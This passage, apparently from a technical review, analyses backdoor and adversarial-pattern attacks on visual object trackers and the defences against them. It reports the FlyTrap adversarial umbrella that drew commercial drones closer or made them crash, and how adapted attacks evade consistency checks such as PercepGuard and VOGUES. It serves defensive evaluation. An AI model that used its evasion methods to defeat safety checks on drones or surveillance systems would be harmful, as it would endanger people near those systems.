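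To find a person who has never had a bounding box, the defender needs evidence that doesn't come from the compromised detector. A second detector or a pose estimator, which locates joints and limbs, could detect a person the tracker has missed. But it might miss the same person if it was trained on the same poisoned data as the compromised detector or started from the same tampered weights. VisionGuard's evidence is also independent of the detector, but it depends on the camera's own motion, and a camera fixed to a wall has none.

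### A hard test with an umbrella

*FlyTrap* (accepted for NDSS 2026) shows how well such checks work against an attacker who prepares for them. It targets drones that follow a person with a single-object tracker. The drone judges distance by the size of the box the tracker draws around the person, and flies closer if the box shrinks. When the attacker opens an umbrella printed with an adversarial pattern, the tracker puts a small box on part of the pattern. If the box is half as wide as it should be, the drone roughly halves its distance. The attack was tested on three commercial drones, with ten flights each. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres from the attacker came within 9 metres in six flights. A DJI Neo crashed in six flights and a HoverAir in eight.

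Nobody had tampered with the trackers, so this was not a backdoor, but its effect is close to that of the box-shrinking backdoors. Checking the output is a similar task in both cases.

Xie and colleagues tested the defences on four single-object trackers, comparing the ordinary attack with a version designed to look consistent. To evade PercepGuard, they kept the false box human-shaped. To evade VOGUES, they also made the pattern fool a separate detector and a pose estimator. The table gives average alarm rates.

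| Check | Normal tracking | Plain umbrella | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | Not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard caught most instances of the ordinary attack but almost none of the adapted one. VOGUES still raised an alarm for the adapted attack about half the time, but it did so even more often for a harmless umbrella. Its user would have to accept frequent false alarms on rainy days or choose a setting that lets the attack through. Adapting the attack lowered its score on the recorded videos by only about 10 points at most.

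Xie and colleagues tested VisionGuard in a flight simulator. It missed the attack at every threshold they tried, including some that caused false alarms during normal tracking. VisionGuard flags jerky movement, but the drone approached smoothly because a single-object tracker's errors tend to persist from frame to frame. The test used only one attack sequence and one normal sequence, each about 130 frames long.

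The test of VOGUES was also imperfect. Xie and colleagues had to retrain a part that its developers had not released, and they converted the system from multi-object to single-object tracking. They ran the adapted attacks on recorded videos with full knowledge of the trackers, while the flights with commercial drones used an unadapted pattern. The study therefore doesn't show that an adapted umbrella can defeat a consistency check in flight.

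Its general finding is still bad for defenders, because checks that work against an unprepared attacker can fail against one who designs the attack to pass them. The result also makes the resistance reported by Muller and colleagues less reassuring. Needing a much stronger perturbation is a serious obstacle for an attacker whose pattern has to be faint, but an umbrella offers a large surface that can be printed in any colours.

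PercepGuard may be the easier check for a backdoor attacker to evade. Someone who can train a tracker to shrink its box can also train it to shrink the box slowly and preserve its proportions. VOGUES is harder to evade because it uses other models that the attacker has not poisoned. The trigger would have to cause errors in those models too, which a plain square or a mug is unlikely to do.

### A second camera or a depth sensor

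A second camera with a different view of the scene can provide independent evidence, even if it runs the same model. In the T-shirt experiments on detectors, the backdoored models detected the wearer when the printed bear faced away from the camera, so a camera on the opposite side of a square could detect someone the first camera misses. The second camera doesn't help if both run the same backdoored model and the trigger looks similar from all sides, as a ball or an open umbrella does.

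A depth sensor measures the distance to surfaces regardless of what is printed on them. If it detects a moving, person-sized shape where the tracker reports nothing, the system can raise an alarm. It could also reveal that the tracker's box has shrunk. If a drone estimates distance from box size and the box shrinks to half its width, its estimate for a person 12 metres away doubles to 24 metres, while a depth sensor with sufficient range would still measure about 12.

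The comparison should use the raw measurements from each sensor, because poisoned data could train a single network that combines video and depth to ignore the depth reading whenever the trigger is visible. Changing the sensor alone isn't enough, since Yin et al. showed that heat can trigger a backdoor in a detector that uses thermal images. There seem to be no public tests of these cross-checks on a backdoored tracker.

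### Trackers that relearn their target

DiMP, the tracker that keeps updating its model of the target, largely resisted clean-label BadTrack in Huang and colleagues' tests. The table gives its AUC on LaSOT.

| DiMP's training data | No trigger | Trigger on target |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 55.30 | 54.67 |
| Clean-label BadTrack | 54.40 | 49.56 |

The trigger lowers the backdoored DiMP's score by about 5 points, compared with 51 for OSTrack. The unpoisoned DiMP loses less than 1 point, so the poisoning planted a weak backdoor.

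Relearning may explain DiMP's resistance. After following a target with a chessboard on it for a few frames, the tracker can learn that the chessboard belongs to the target, which counteracts the association with background learned from the poisoned data. Huang and colleagues suggest designing online learning specifically to resist such attacks.

BadTrack also chooses its trigger positions for trackers with a template and a search region, which DiMP lacks, so the attack may have failed partly because the poisoned images didn't suit DiMP. Running the same backdoored DiMP with its updates switched off would help separate the two explanations.

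Even if relearning helps, it can also benefit the attacker, because a tracker that updates itself from its own boxes will learn from wrong ones too. If a backdoor gradually moves the box from a person onto a bag, each update makes the bag a larger part of the tracker's model of its target, and the error could continue after the trigger is out of sight.
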